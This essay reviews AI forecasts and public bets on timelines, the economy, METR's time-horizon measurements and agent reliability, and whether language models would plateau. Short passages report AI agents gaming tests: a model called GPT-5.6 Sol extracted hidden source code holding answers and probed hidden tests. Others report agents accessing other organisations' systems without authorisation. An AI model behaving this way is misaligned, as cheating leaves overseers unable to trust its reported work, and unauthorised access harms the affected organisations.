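- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO)
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed
- a Tesla that drives itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Two people accepted the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, two years before the earlier deadline. In Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett explained that his timelines had been too long and that he had chosen the milestones carelessly. Existing trends already implied that he would lose unless progress slowed a lot. He later thought it had been a bad bet even for someone who expected AGI fairly late.

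This bet did distinguish between competing views of the years up to 2026, at least on benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence on broader questions. Barnett had argued from the start that AI could do well on a handful of tests long before it reshaped the economy, and losing the bet did not refute that. The bet also came three years before AI 2027, so its result counts against scepticism about fast benchmark progress and only indirectly supports the scenario.

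The IMO was also the subject of a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress. Both thought it unlikely that an AI would win gold by the end of 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives Yudkowsky's estimate as 16% and Christiano's as 8%. Google and OpenAI both reported gold-level results in July 2025. The likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky, which should move an undecided reader from 50% to 67% in his favour on this one question.

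Even this apparently simple question led to an argument about wording. In Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped to settle the bet by asking whether an AI built before the contest was able to get gold, which would avoid judgment calls about overfitting. The two sides of a similar $500 bet, described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, named Zvi Mowshowitz in advance to settle any disagreement.

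One bet concerned the AI business. On 8 May 2025, Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 against $25,000. Remmelt, who is no relation to Musk's critics above and posts under that single name, wins if at least two of these happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
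- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

He needed a better than 17% chance of winning to expect a profit, and he thought he had about 25%. Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster, put that chance at about 4%, so both expected to profit from the bet.

By late 2026 none of the three companies was anywhere near its threshold, and Remmelt had all but lost. At its run rate at the end of 2025, OpenAI was earning about as much in a month as the threshold for a whole year. But the terms never fitted Remmelt's theory very well. All three criteria measure revenue, whereas he thought a crash, which he expected by 2029, would most plausibly hit investment, while subscription revenue might mostly hold up.

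AI 2027 forecast that AI revenue would soar, which implies almost no chance of a crash on these terms. Remmelt put the chance of no crash at 75%, so the outcome favours AI 2027 over him by about 1.3 to 1. It doesn't favour AI 2027 over Abramovitch, who also expected slower progress than the scenario describes but won by betting that AI companies would keep growing.

### Wagers on the economy

Several skeptics have preferred to bet on economic statistics, partly because this avoids having to define AGI. Vasco Grilo, who says he mostly thinks of AI as normal technology, has offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines or their supposed consequences. In May 2025, he agreed to donate $2,000 if US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027, and the forecaster David Manheim agreed to donate $1,000 if it does not (Grilo, 2025, *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*).

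Manheim needs only a one-in-three chance of winning to break even, and he described the bet as close to fair by his own estimate. His reasons were only partly about AI, since he was also pessimistic about US economic policy and thought a recession was becoming more likely. If unemployment passes 8%, the two sides will still have to argue about the cause. One commenter, Thomas Kwa, thought Grilo had the better side because 2027 was too soon for AI to push so many people out of work, though 2029 "could be a different story".

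In the best-known offer, made in February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer proposed to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would stay basically normal until 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander* lists the 17 conditions that must all hold for him to win. They include unemployment of no more than 18%, real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and no occupational category losing half its jobs.

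Most of these limits are very wide. The economy could grow by 10% a year for three years without exceeding the GDP limit. In an unsigned comment on Kling's *AI and the Economy*, the writer, evidently deBoer, explained that he wanted limits that an ordinary disaster would not breach, because unemployment had reached 15% five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI.

Yet traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, gave him only a 61% chance, and the economist Arnold Kling gave him about 60%. The number of conditions partly explains these odds. If each had a 97% chance and they were independent, all 17 would hold only 60% of the time. But they aren't independent, since a single upheaval could break several at once. On Manifold, the prices of five of the conditions ranged from 71% to 86%. Multiplying those five gives 34%, well below the price for all 17, so the traders seem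 to have expected that if one condition failed, others would too.

The occupations condition was the weakest, at 71%. DeBoer did not say whether he meant broad occupational groups or narrow ones such as interpreters and translators. On the narrow reading, he could lose $5,000 even if nearly everyone would call the economy normal.

Alexander turned down the three-year version. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* reports that he replied that his median for AGI was "more like early 2030s" and that effects this large might take a few more years. He offered to make the same bet for 2036. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one.

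That seems unfair to Alexander, whose stated views give him little reason to take the original bet. In *My AI Opinions*, posted on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he defined AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2034. He also gave a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs within three years of AGI. Multiplying the two 25% figures gives about a 6% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and then spreads that quickly, which could take until the end of 2030. This is not Alexander's chance of winning, because deBoer could lose over something much smaller, but Alexander would need a chance above 50% to justify a bet at even odds.

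DeBoer's criticism applies better to people who made short-term claims. That February, for example, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. The criticism also partly applies to AI 2027 itself, since readers could easily mistake its dates for Alexander's own forecast.

In August 2026, a group of economists, philosophers and technologists agreed on a longer and larger bet about whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 that it will, while the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 that it won't. At those stakes, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%, so MacAskill can take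 the bet while thinking that he will probably lose.

Moll (2026) sets terms meant to prevent several disputes. The bet uses a specified official data series and measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession cannot decide it. Only humans count as population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

### Why so few people accept

The most common problem is that one side may be unable to enjoy its winnings. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone cannot collect if they are right, and someone who expects an enormous boom may not care about $5,000 when it comes. The usual solution is to pay the pessimist first. Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a 2024 bet in which he pays €10,000 up front and gets back twice that if humanity survives to the end of 2027. He calculated that he needed to receive 60% of the promised money on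 average to match a 5% annual return elsewhere.

This bet is in effect a high-interest loan, and the lender has to trust the borrower to repay it. Humanity's survival until 2030 will not count against AI 2027, because people last that long even in the scenario's dark ending.

A bet without payment up front can be unattractive even to someone who expects to win. A critic of Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 offer pointed out that someone who won by betting on short timelines would have tied up money for eight years to gain 33%, less than he expected from an index fund. Conversely, Manheim noted that money would be worth more to him if unemployment rose, so he could reasonably accept slightly poor odds as insurance. Remmelt also treated his bet as a hedge, and planned to spend any winnings on organising against weakened AI companies. In both cases, the odds are a less reliable guide to what the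 bettor believes.

Stakes can also be too small to matter. A $10 million bet would hardly affect Musk's finances, but losing it to Marcus would be embarrassing. In a discussion of smaller bets with Remmelt, Abramovitch said that larger sums make people a little more serious, and a commenter replied that what matters is the size relative to someone's income. Grilo found one possible opponent who thought $10,000 might be too little to be worth the trouble and suggested a deal starting with $50,000, a large part of Grilo's savings.

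Grilo also tried to bet with Kwa, who had given a probability above 25% that global energy use would rise by over a quarter in a single year before 2035. Grilo offered to pay him $12,000 if that happened and receive $4,000 if it did not, so Kwa would break even at a probability of 25%. Kwa thought the bet favourable but said he could probably get better odds on something so unlikely in financial markets. He suggested Eli Lifland instead. Grilo offered Lifland the same terms, but Lifland did not reply in that discussion.

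The failed negotiation over the $50,000 bet showed where the two sides disagreed. The proposed bet was on whether AI could automate a senior software engineer's job by 2031. Grilo replied that he expected AI to have largely automated software engineering by then, but he doubted that this would lead to explosive economic growth.

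## The forecast that AI agents would stay unreliable

Unlike Grilo, other critics doubted that agents would become dependable enough to take over much work. In January 2025, Marcus predicted that agents would stay "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on his work with Kapoor, Narayanan describes a gap between capability and reliability. A model is capable of a task if it can do it on a good attempt, but a useful product has to do it nearly every time. Narayanan lists this gap among the "speed limits" that slow the conversion of models into products.

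A year before Newport's review of 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, had expected a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport judged that none of this had happened and that nobody yet knew how to build the promised digital employees. Marcus told him that language models could never deliver them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was less dismissive and spoke of a "Decade of the Agent".

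Some of these claims are about how reliable agents are, and others are about whether they will improve. An agent that fails half of all one-hour tasks this year and half of all twelve-hour tasks next year is unreliable in both years, but it has improved greatly. Marcus's prediction for 2025 and Newport's verdict are about how reliable agents are. Marcus's "never" is about whether they will improve, and so is any argument that agents will be too unreliable to matter by 2027.

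In early 2025, hardly anyone disputed that AI agents were unreliable. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon metric, said that agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

### How METR fits success to task length

METR's software tasks provide the best-known record of the trend. The length of a task is usually an average of the times that skilled contractors needed to finish it. A model attempts each task about eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve to the results:

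P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which (t/h)^β equals 1/4, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable. A model that passes some very long tasks but fails some short ones gets a low β and a flat curve, so its 80% horizon is far below its 50% horizon.

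In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from those estimates, and the last two from later measurements.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
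| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The five models in the January table all came out in 2025, and the intervals for the first and last don't overlap, so noise can't explain the growth over that year. The exact pace is less certain. Since 2024 the horizon had doubled every 89 days on the new set of tasks, against 109 days on the old set. The two rates differ partly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones.

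In March, METR fixed a mistake in how it fits its curves. A penalty term had made every curve slightly too flat, which raised 50% horizons for strong models and lowered 80% horizons for nearly all models. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the January figures above do not.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, had forecast in January that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be less than about 15. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, half her median. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

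### Why the measurements break down above 16 hours

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes more than 30. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. When METR added Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

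In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR (2026) concluded that the model's time horizon depends heavily on how one treats these attempts. The Decoder gives a range from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours.

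Cheating of this kind is a form of unreliability. An employer who can check work only with automatic tests might accept the result and discover much later that the agent never did the job. Marcus's critics tend to cite the height of METR's curve against him, but the cheating that helped make the curve hard to measure in 2026 supports his view of how reliable agents were.

### From 50% to 99% reliability

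Few people would hire an assistant who fails half the time. On METR's older task set, Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 289 minutes (its 50% horizon), but an 80% chance only on tasks that take 27 minutes (its 80% horizon). How surprising this gap is depends on how agents fail.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task. Its chance of success then halves with each additional h minutes, much as a radioactive sample decays:

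P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Under this model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, since 0.5^0.32 is about 0.8. For Opus 4.5, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate of 27 minutes. The table compares Ord's model with the curve implied by METR's two figures, which has a β of about 0.58.

| Success rate | Ord's constant failure rate | METR's type of curve |
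|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

METR does not report horizons at 90% or 99%, so the last two rows show only what each curve would imply if it continued to hold.

Opus 4.5 therefore failed much more often on short tasks than its results on long ones would predict if its failure rate were constant. One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such an agent fails partly by chance and partly because of particular weaknesses. Its users can learn which tasks to give it, but asking it to retry a failed task will often not help.

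The gap may also be smaller than it looks. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that a capable model almost never fails very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one. Other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably also lower these horizons.

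METR also tried a more general version of Ord's model, in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. This version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting about as well as the standard curve did. METR's data therefore don't show whether a model with a five-hour horizon is 99% reliable for minutes or for seconds.

The difference matters because, as METR (2026) notes in its answers to critics, some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

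METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at 50%. On Ord's model, the 99% horizon is 1/69 as long as the 50% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. If both horizons double every four months, agents would become 99% reliable at a given task length roughly two years after reaching 50%. On METR's type of curve, the gap is about 11 doublings, or nearly four years. Critics could therefore be right for years that agents are too unreliable for serious work, even if agents improve as fast as AI 2027 forecasts.

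### METR's critics and its answers

Several critics think METR's graph is weak evidence about both the level and the trend of agents' reliability. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are scored automatically, involve no cooperation, and seldom penalize mistakes. METR had itself listed these differences from real work. It compares its tasks to what a new hire without background knowledge could do, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR therefore concedes most of Witkin's argument about the level of reliability.

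Witkin also objects to the small and unrepresentative group of people whose times define the task lengths. METR answers that adding random errors to those times barely changed its results. It argues that even errors related to a task's length would not affect the doubling time much, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000. That is a good defence of the long-run trend but a weaker one of recent changes in pace. METR researcher Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human times. If METR's estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

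A second criticism is that human time is the wrong measure of difficulty. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay Marcus published, praises the care that went into the tasks but calls the premise flawed. One task, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took experts nearly 24 hours on average, and it is not obvious that this time measures how hard the task is for a machine. METR agrees that human time is a very imperfect proxy. It also says it can't explain why, on OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test of freelance programming, the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it.

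*How to game the METR plot* raises a third problem. In 2025, when the best models had horizons between one and four hours, METR had only 14 tasks in that range, and their topics were public. An AI company could therefore train on similar problems, even by accident. In the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a METR author explained that good tasks are expensive, so the team made as few as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

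METR later tested how much the public tasks matter. Leaving them out changed most 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, to about seven hours. Nearly all of that drop came from a few research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

When METR combined this change with a correction for errors in task length, its lowest estimate for Opus 4.6 was a little over five hours. That is still about five times the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a year earlier. The critics have good reasons to distrust any single point on the graph, but their objections don't account for the growth on this kind of task.

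It is much less clear that the growth carries over to other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and click, partly because models process images poorly. That fits Newport's account of 2025, since booking hotels and filling in forms depend on this skill. Computer use has since improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a version of OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Even the better score leaves a lot of work undone, and if it includes credit for partly finished tasks, the share of tasks fully completed is lower than 72.6%.

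### Agents at work inside AI companies

The most informative evidence on real work comes from OpenAI, which began in September 2026 to publish how often agents succeed at tasks inside the company. Its November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often they finish research tasks without human help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
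| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, nearly two-thirds of the longer tasks still failed or needed a person to step in, but the success rate on those tasks had more than doubled in seven months. A reader who looked only at the right-hand column could therefore think the critics were correct, while comparing the two columns could lead to the opposite conclusion.

Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. Because agents can do such work but not reliably, someone has to check all of it, which costs money.

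Naam focuses on the 80% horizon, which he estimates from company data at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after a generous adjustment for vague instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, and the original AI 2027 curve is more than 100 times too high. He accepts that a gap was foreseeable. METR had estimated that an expert familiar with a project might work up to ten times faster than its contractors, and the AI 2027 team knew this.

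His claim that the gap is growing depends partly on the choice of 80%. A METR-style curve fitted to OpenAI's two figures for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, not far from the pace on METR's tests. The same curves give an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, almost no change. This is only suggestive, because each curve rests on two points and the 80% horizons are extrapolated well beyond them. But it would explain how OpenAI can report rapid progress while Naam sees very little. Agents would be succeeding at more of the long tasks they used to fail, without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

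Data from real work might also understate the improvement, because as agents get better, researchers are likely to trust them with harder jobs of the same length. The success rate can then stay flat even though the agents would do far better on last year's jobs. A fixed set of test tasks avoids this problem but has the unrealistic conditions that Witkin complains about.

METR has moved towards tasks without a simple pass mark. In one, an agent tries to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster in a public contest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models each got up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. METR estimates, with some uncertainty, that human contributors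 spend roughly $2,500 worth of time on each 1% gain.

When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used a cheaper version of this contest as one of five tasks, along with a test of judging conceptual arguments. METR published a broader update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential where a computer can check the answer, but models were weaker where success requires judgment.

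In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI that METR's staff would find useful, and the staff found none of them useful. METR still rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended work.

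### Scoring the forecast

The forecast was right about 2025 and about much of the work that companies gave to agents in 2026. But AI 2027 also predicted that agents would be unreliable in 2025, and neither Marcus nor Narayanan said what success rate would count as reliable.

The 80% horizon does separate the two sides. AI 2027's curve predicted that it would reach four hours by the end of 2025. In August, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models. A commenter called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would improve on GPT-5 eightfold in time. The commenter was right about the deadline, as Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes in November. But Naam's version of METR's chart has Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the prediction was only months late on METR's tasks. GPT-5's small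 gain was not a sign that reliability was levelling off.

Marcus's "never" has no deadline, so events can't refute it yet, but the trend is against it wherever a computer can check the work. His exception for "very narrow use cases" has also become hard to call narrow, since it now has to include several hours of programming at a time, a good deal of data analysis, and nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI.

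Narayanan's version has held up best because it never implied that agents would stop improving. He predicted that what models can sometimes do would stay ahead of what they can do reliably, and both METR's tests and OpenAI's internal data support this. The forecast would fail if 80% horizons on real work started to catch up with 50% horizons, but OpenAI's figures up to October 2026 don't show this happening.

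## The forecast that language models would plateau

Narayanan expected models to keep improving, but Taylor Gordon Lunt, a programmer, expected large language models to plateau, meaning that their gains in capability would slow down and stay slow. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) makes about 20 predictions for the end of 2027, based mainly on this expected plateau. Nearly all of them describe a world much like that of 2025, in which AI still adds less than 25% to Lunt's own productivity.

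Lunt's forecast for 2027 is closer than it looks to those of Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027. In the comments on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lifland agreed with most of Lunt's list as a median forecast, because he had given only about a one-in-five chance to progress as fast as the scenario's or faster. Kokotajlo also thought that a superhuman coder would probably not arrive by the end of 2027, but he expected one within about five years. Lunt thought it would take until at least 2037. When Kokotajlo asked for a date, Lunt named 2050 and called the estimate "essentially worthless".

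Most of Lunt's predictions are therefore poor tests of whether he or the people he was criticising were right. One exception is his prediction that people would broadly acknowledge a plateau by the end of 2027. Lifland gave that less than a 50% chance, though he wasn't very confident.

### Shallow and deep thinking

Lunt divides human thought into two kinds. Shallow thinking covers recall, ordinary conversation and any step-by-step reasoning, even very long arithmetic. Deep thinking happens when the unconscious mind finds a new and useful connection, as in a clever joke, a business idea or a scientific breakthrough. Nobody has written down a procedure for inventing good jokes, and Lunt suspects that any such procedure would take forever because it would have to search through so many combinations of ideas. He thinks models have become much better at shallow thinking, which he guesses makes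 up 90% of human thinking, but hardly any better at deep thinking.

Lunt blames the architecture. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it passes information through a fixed stack of layers. GPT-3 had 96 layers and was 49,152 units wide at its widest. Lunt argues that such a wide network can memorise patterns where a smaller one would have to find the general principle. The wide network might learn separately in psychology and in software testing that correlation does not imply causation, and never connect the two.

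He also argues that 96 layers are too few for some calculations. His example is the Collatz sequence, in which you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1. A model that has not memorised this answer cannot work it out in a single pass through 96 layers.

Finally, information moves through the layers in only one direction, so the model cannot return to an earlier layer when an idea fails. Lunt believed that the model also loses its intermediate results each time it starts a new token. He compared this to solving a hard problem while someone wipes your memory every ten seconds, when you can write only one word between wipes and keep only what you have written. Models can now write out their reasoning before they answer, a technique called chain of thought, which Lunt considers a hack that is "better than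 nothing".

### Problems with the architectural argument

The claim about lost memory is mostly wrong. When a model works on a new token, each layer can use what the layer below produced for every earlier token. After a commenter pointed out that models keep this earlier information, Lunt said he had only a lay understanding of how they work and narrowed his claim. The internal work a layer does before producing its output isn't available to later tokens, so the model may have to repeat it. Another commenter, Radford Neal, replied that this work is not deep, so repeating it may not matter much.

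A conclusion that the model reaches in its top layers still cannot feed into the lower layers for the next token unless the model writes it down. Chain of thought lets the model do this, so the limit of 96 steps applies to each token and not to the whole answer. A model can write out all 111 steps of Lunt's example.

Kokotajlo accepted that this is inefficient but argued that it may not matter. He imagined a person who loses their short-term memory every ten seconds but has an implant for thinking directly into a text file, and years of practice with it. That person would think less efficiently than other people, but far better than a beginner with the same handicap. He argued that the first superhuman coder could be just as inefficient, much as the first aeroplanes were poor by today's standards.

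Another commenter objected that the brain is also wide and shallow. A neuron needs about a millisecond to influence its neighbours, so a conscious reaction that takes 200 milliseconds can involve a chain of at most 200 neurons. Lunt answered that nobody does deep thinking in 200 milliseconds, and that comedians write for hours every day to produce about one hour of good material a year. The answer is fair because activity in the brain can loop for as long as the comedian keeps working. A model that reasons in text also loops, but it can only carry information from one step to the next through the text.

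In a later exchange, *Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking*, Lunt granted that basically any architecture would be enough if scaled up far enough, but he thinks the necessary scale is out of reach. This turns a claim about what language models cannot do into one about the resources they would need, which he does not estimate. His intuition comes from watching models fail at real programming problems, and he says he is guessing.

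### Lunt's predictions with a year to go

In the table, "too early" means that the result depends mostly on what happens in 2027.

| Prediction for the end of 2027 | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People broadly acknowledge that language models are plateauing | Failing | Many experts moved the other way in early 2026 |
| AI makes no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident | Disputed | The mathematical results of 2026 count against it, but Lunt gives no credit for work in which people helped |
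| AI does not outperform most AI researchers or coders | Disputed | Agents do well at many programming tasks but often fail at longer pieces of work |
| Models still make basic mistakes that a five-year-old would not | Disputed | Lunt saw about one elementary mistake a day in January 2026, but there is no agreed measure |
| Models still reason in text | Holding, as far as outsiders can tell | AI 2027 has the change in March 2027 |
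| AI can beat a wide variety of video games it has not played before | Too early, but on course | Scores on unfamiliar games rose quickly in 2026 |
| No useful humanoid robots, except as demonstrations | Too early | "Useful" has no measure, so a pilot project could count either way |
| No car that drives well enough for its buyer never to have to | Disputed | Waymo's cars drive themselves, but the company sells rides and not cars |
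| No president seriously discusses nationalising AI, and no Chinese spies steal a leading model | Too early | AI 2027 has these events in 2027 |
| Nothing particularly scary happens | Failing | AI companies lost control of some of their agents |

The prediction that a plateau would be broadly acknowledged looked plausible at the end of 2025, when Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that many would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a period of scepticism in 2025, but says that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. A Redwood Research author who had expected progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025 came to expect it to be a good deal faster. The prediction could still come true before its deadline, but opinion would have to change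 a great deal.

Lunt also predicted a broader discussion about what will have to replace language models, and that part of his forecast has done better, though people can evidently discuss what models lack without agreeing that they have stopped improving. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that models seem to lack continual learning, the ability to form new hunches about information they encounter while working. Lunt now considers this more important than he did, because a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed while it reasons. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubted that researchers would put their full effort into finding a new approach until scaling stops producing gains, and thought that might not happen before AGI.

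Lunt's forecast that nothing particularly scary would happen has fared worst. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training. Lunt had excepted only the "hype-driven scariness" of 2025, but these incidents were real. He could still argue that they weren't particularly scary, since nothing in 2026 came close to the scenario's dark ending.

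The prediction about video games is unusual because it is optimistic. In AI 2027, Agent-1 still fails at unfamiliar games in early 2026. In March 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small games that people can solve without instructions, was about 0.5%. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard setup by September. Lunt expected this kind of progress to come from better memory, reasoning and agency, not from greater intelligence.

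His prediction that models will still reason in text is awkward for his argument, because if it comes true, models will have made all their gains since 2025 without the new architecture he considered necessary for deep thinking.

### The bear case and the medium scenario

In March 2025, a month before AI 2027 appeared, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment on LessWrong, reached similar conclusions in *A Bear Case*. He predicted that no known way of improving AI would lead to AGI. Progress would continue, but it would have less and less to do with models "getting generally smarter". He expected language models to be very useful tools by the 2030s, but nothing more. He also expected that someone would find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone would die within a year of that.

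Several of his claims have dates or conditions:

- GPT-5 would be less of an improvement on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had been on GPT-4, and the pattern would continue through GPT-6. This is hard to score because he meant models trained with vastly more computing power. He already suspected that OpenAI would put the name GPT-5 on a combination of its existing products.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, would not carry over much to areas where answers are hard to check. This has held up fairly well. METR still found models weaker at tasks that require judgment in November 2026, although they had improved at those too.
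- Agents were as bad at staying on target as in the days of GPT-3.5. The growth of time horizons since then is strong evidence against this, at least for software.
- His doubts about his own view would mostly disappear by the end of 2025. He presumably expected a year of disappointing models, and many experts instead became more confident of fast progress soon afterwards.

Ruthenis also wrote that AI "solving" mathematics might invalidate the rest of his predictions, though he did not expect this to happen. AI has not solved mathematics, but it has come much closer than he expected. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra first concluded that AI had beaten her forecast about publishing in a top mathematics journal, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

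*A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025), written in response to AI 2027's call for rival accounts, describes a different kind of plateau. In it, the easy gains from reasoning models run out around the release of GPT-5. By the winter of 2026–27, AI has beaten most of the benchmarks of 2025, but each further gain in intelligence is slow and expensive. In spring 2027, about 4% of people are still smarter than the best models.

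In the story, this plateau is high enough to overturn the economy. Unemployment reaches 6% in the winter of 2026–27 and 25% by the end of 2029, because most jobs do not require exceptional intelligence. The story's forecast for agents was too optimistic. It has them becoming about as reliable as people in the summer of 2026, but OpenAI's internal figures for October 2026 show agents still well short of this.

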